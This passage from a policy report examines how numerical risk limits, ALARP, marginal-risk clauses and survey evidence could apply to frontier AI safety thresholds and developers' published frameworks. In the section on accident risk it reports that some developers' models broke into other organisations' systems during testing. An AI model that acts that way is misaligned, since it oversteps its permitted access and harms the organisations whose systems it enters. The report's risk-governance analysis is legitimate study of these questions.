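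The limits also apply to different units. The UK's nuclear limit applies to each plant, so a country with 20 plants at the limit accepts about 20 times as much risk in total. Aviation's limit applies to each hour of flight. If aircraft flew 10 million hours a year at that limit, one such failure would happen every century on average. At 100 million hours, there would be one every decade. An AI limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry, and the total risk would differ greatly between them.

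Koessler and colleagues report that regulators have usually copied their risk limits from another industry or country. Some have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators, for example, calculated how much economic benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to shipping. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific advance never reaches the company that made it possible.

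If AI's benefits are much larger than a chemical plant's, they could justify a more lenient risk limit. But this argument supports accepting risk only where reducing it would mean giving up some of those benefits. It doesn't justify leaving a model's weights unsecured, because securing them costs the developer money but takes nothing away from users.

People from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed numerical limits with AI experts at the AI Action Summit. The OECD, which helped to convene the meeting, reports that the main obstacles participants saw were that AI has little history of accidents to learn from and that general-purpose systems can cause harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

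### As low as reasonably practicable

Many regulators set two limits for the same risk. Above the upper limit, they don't allow the activity. Below the lower one, they consider the risk broadly acceptable and ask for nothing more. Between the two, the operator has to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the expense and effort of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. This requirement comes from a 1974 British law on safety at work.

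For a British nuclear plant, the middle range runs from a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a member of the public to a one-in-10,000 chance. A plant anywhere in that range has to keep looking for worthwhile improvements. An AI developer following a simple if-then policy has no such duty while its model stays below the threshold.

In the worked example, ALARP would change this by requiring the developer to do more as the risk rises. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and a regulator values preventing one death at $10 million. At the start of the climb, a 0.01% annual risk means one expected death a year, so safeguards that remove 90% of the risk are worth $9 million a year. Just below the first threshold, at 0.16%, the same safeguards are worth $144 million a year. ALARP would require the developer to spend at least that much if necessary, because it allows a developer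 to refuse a safeguard only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cheap safeguards would therefore become compulsory long before expensive ones.

Koessler and colleagues note that critics of ALARP call it vague and argue that it makes people too cautious and holds back innovation. Vagueness would be a particular problem in AI. If the risk estimate in the example could be ten times too high or too low, the safeguards just below the threshold might be worth anything from $14 million to $1.4 billion a year. A developer that made its own estimate could justify almost any decision about an expensive safeguard. ALARP would work better for inexpensive measures, which are worth having even if the risk estimate is low.

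Experts seem to support setting upper and lower limits on acceptable risk, and keeping any risk between them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.25 for an upper limit, 0.91 for a lower limit, and 0.90 for the ALARP rule.

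The second draft of the European Union's code of practice, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), also addressed risk in the middle range. It asked companies to say when they would stop because their safeguards did not keep risk below an unacceptable level, or did not appropriately reduce a lower risk.

Regulators generally set two limits on risk, a maximum and a broadly acceptable level about 100 times lower. Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed putting the ASL-4 threshold at the maximum and the ASL-3 threshold at the broadly acceptable level, which is why they wanted the ASL-3 threshold to be 100 times lower. A model that needs no new safeguards would then pose a risk that regulators elsewhere would also leave alone.

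Under the most lenient limits, ASL-3 safeguards would begin at a yearly risk of one in a million and ASL-4 safeguards at one in 10,000. If ASL-3 safeguards removed 90% of the risk, a model just below ASL-4 would pose a yearly risk of one in 100,000. Under the proposal, the limits would be proportionally lower for events that could kill far more than 1,000 people.

The central estimates for biology suggested that AI just below various capability levels might add 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points of risk a year, which is 1,000 to 12,000 times the proposed ASL-3 line. Those estimates describe AI in general, not one company's model, but the difference is so large that the proposal would probably require ASL-3 safeguards for almost any model that gave real help with biological weapons, nearly eliminating the gap below ASL-3 in that domain.

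### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer choose a limit on risk and then work out which capability would exceed it. One of their main reasons is that a company has to commit in advance. Once a valuable model is ready, the company has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and a vague threshold makes that easy. For example, when Anthropic changed its standard for critical errors in the Mythos Preview trial, outsiders had no fixed limit to judge the change against.

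A risk limit also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, because the regulator only has to check that the risk stays within the limit. If the regulator required a particular classifier instead, it might be stuck with that classifier after something better appeared.

The result is hard to check, though. Koessler and colleagues point out that no single organisation has all the information needed to do so. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points. Companies also benefit from low risk estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, which makes it harder for any of them to skew the overall estimate.

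Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range rather than a clear line. They still favour setting "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, since waiting for reliable estimates would mean acting only after the harm had occurred.

Righetti's inputs for a lone attacker with a known virus show how hard a strict limit would be to test. The table again assumes that each input changes linearly as AI improves. It shows the percentage of science and engineering graduates who could make the virus when AI reaches each limit, compared with 1% without AI. The last column roughly estimates how many people a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

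| Limit on added annual risk | Graduates who could make the virus | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 11% | 80 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.6% | 1,100 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 1.2% | 56,000 |

The bottom row uses the limit that Anderson-Samways and colleagues gave as an example. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had 153 participants in total, so nobody will run one with 112,000. A trial of practical size can only confirm that a model is far over the limit, so a company that adopted this limit would have to set its threshold using easier tasks, tests of individual steps or expert judgment, and leave a wide margin for error.

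For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions for now, not determine them. If an estimate showed that a capability threshold allowed too much risk, a company could still keep the threshold because the capability was very useful or the estimate was unreliable. This is reasonable given the state of the science, but it allows some of the motivated reasoning that the limit was supposed to prevent. They also suggest a stronger version, in which the company would have to tell its board or a regulator whenever an estimate exceeded the limit. The regulator might also be able to veto the decision.

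The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were just as cautious. They strongly favoured examining a model further if it exceeded a risk limit (1.49), but their average answer on a strict rule against deployment was neutral (0.00). They worried about unreliable estimates (1.23) and about companies playing down risks (1.44).

### How developers' stated tolerances score

SaferAI graded the published policies of 12 companies in December 2025, using criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the highest score for setting a risk tolerance was Meta's 22%, followed by OpenAI's 16% and xAI's 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

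Several companies described the harm they wanted to prevent, but none gave an acceptable probability for it. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm but didn't say what probability of it would be too high. xAI set a lower threshold for harm from misuse than OpenAI, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Meta earned the highest score by describing specific catastrophic outcomes in each area.

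No company explained how it chose its risk tolerance or showed that its safeguards would keep risk within it. SaferAI found no policy that set a measurable standard for protection against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company takes large risks, because SaferAI graded only what the policies said, and a company could have stricter unpublished limits. SaferAI also deliberately chose an ambitious standard. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would still score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% for governance. That suggests the industry knows how to set up a risk committee but hasn't worked out how to measure catastrophic risk.

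Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the policies that SaferAI graded, and neither new policy gives a numerical risk tolerance. Google DeepMind's Tracked and Critical levels look like the two limits in ALARP, but the company has not said how much risk corresponds to either level.

### When several developers stay below the line

A tolerance that seems reasonable for one company may be too high for an industry. If five developers each run an independent 0.16% risk a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 0.8%. To keep the total at 0.16%, each would have to keep its own risk to about 0.032%.

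American regulators of rocket launches faced a similar problem, with several hazards instead of several companies. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues use the case to show that a limit has to be stricter when it covers a smaller part of the total risk. A company just below its thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and AI research therefore needs a stricter limit in each area than a company close to only one.

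Adding the risks is right only if they are independent, and misuse risks often overlap. Suppose a few people would try to make a biological weapon, and each would use whichever model helped most. A second model with the same abilities and safeguards would give them little they didn't already have. It might let someone continue after the first company banned them, or answer a question that the first model refused. The total risk from five such companies could then be only slightly above 0.16%, and far below 0.8%.

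Overlap lets attackers choose the least protected of the five models, so a company that tightens its safeguards may only send attackers to another company's model.

Accident risk probably adds up across developers more fully than misuse risk does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had models break into other organisations' systems during testing, and each company's accident added to the total. Each new developer that trains and tests such models adds more chances of an accident. A limit on misuse risk therefore makes the most sense for the industry as a whole, while a regulator could reasonably divide a limit on accident risk among companies.

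### What marginal-risk clauses permit

Many policies consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline of what already exists. This is sensible if the baseline leaves out AI, because a model shouldn't count as dangerous for repeating a textbook. But the baseline may also include other companies' models, and then each company can argue that its own model adds little risk because similar ones are already available.

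Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3% before any capable model appears. The first such model raises it to 0.7%, and nine similar models from other companies each add 0.01 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.79%. If a rule lets each company add up to 0.05 points, only the first company breaks it. Once all ten models are available, removing any one would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points, so even the first company can now describe its marginal risk as tiny, although the ten models together have added 0.49 points.

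*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found clauses in several companies' policies that could allow this. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy also let the company take competitors' practices into account.

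Meta built the comparison with other companies' models into its threshold, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under that rule, a model that only matches a competitor's dangerous model may never reach the threshold. The range of models that need no new safeguards therefore grows whenever another company releases a more capable model.

Google DeepMind's current policy applies the concept of marginal risk to models that have already reached a misuse threshold. The company may consider whether similarly capable public models have few safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also judge its security adequate if that security matches or exceeds the protection of comparable models.

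The argument for such clauses is serious. If anyone can download an equally capable model, strict safeguards on a closed one inconvenience its legitimate users and do little to stop an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker protection. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

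Koessler and colleagues also see a problem with including in the baseline the dangerous models that competitors are expected to release soon. If every company does this, each can justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

A fixed baseline avoids most of this. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so another company's release in 2026 doesn't change the threshold. A company could still reasonably consider what competitors offer when choosing safeguards, but it couldn't use their models to argue that its own had never become dangerous.

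Lawmakers differ on the issue. California's Senate Bill 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't rely on this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The European Union's rules are more lenient in one respect. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable where the risk is theft, since a thief would gain little, as long as the comparison covers dangerous abilities and not just general performance.

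### Who should set the limit

Most people exposed to a catastrophe are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer, and they have no say in the risk tolerance it sets for itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk limits, though they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would accept either a government body or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. An industry body would give companies a common standard without giving the public a say.

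Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues rejected leaving the decision to companies.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and others | 1.08 |

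The statement that the process is open to conflicts of interest got one of the highest scores in the survey, 1.54. Respondents wanted input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04), but were less keen on input from the general public (0.66). Some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. That objection is stronger for deciding how to test a model than for deciding how large a chance of disaster is worth taking.

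People in the private sector were less willing to tie capability thresholds to a limit on risk, averaging close to neutral (−0.08) compared with 0.70 for everyone else. Respondents overall gave moderate support to using other industries' risk limits as a guide (0.61), but agreed somewhat more strongly that those limits might not suit AI (0.82).

The survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion. Schuett and colleagues conducted it in autumn 2024, mostly invited people from the OECD's own network, and got answers from fewer than half of those they invited. They also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were a good idea.

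The law still lets companies choose how much risk to tolerate. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own published policies and justify any major change within 30 days. It covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material", but doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as material.

Companies that sign the European code also specify their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that they must do so in advance, so they can't relax their tolerance just before releasing a model. This deals with motivated reasoning, but a company can still choose a high tolerance at the start.

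*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach makes sense while risk estimates are so uncertain, because lawmakers who set a numerical risk limit now might choose a bad one.

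But an official can check only whether a company has kept its promises, and those promises may allow a lot of risk. A developer that published a tolerance for a 1% annual risk of a biological catastrophe, and stayed within it, would not exceed any numerical limit in California's law.
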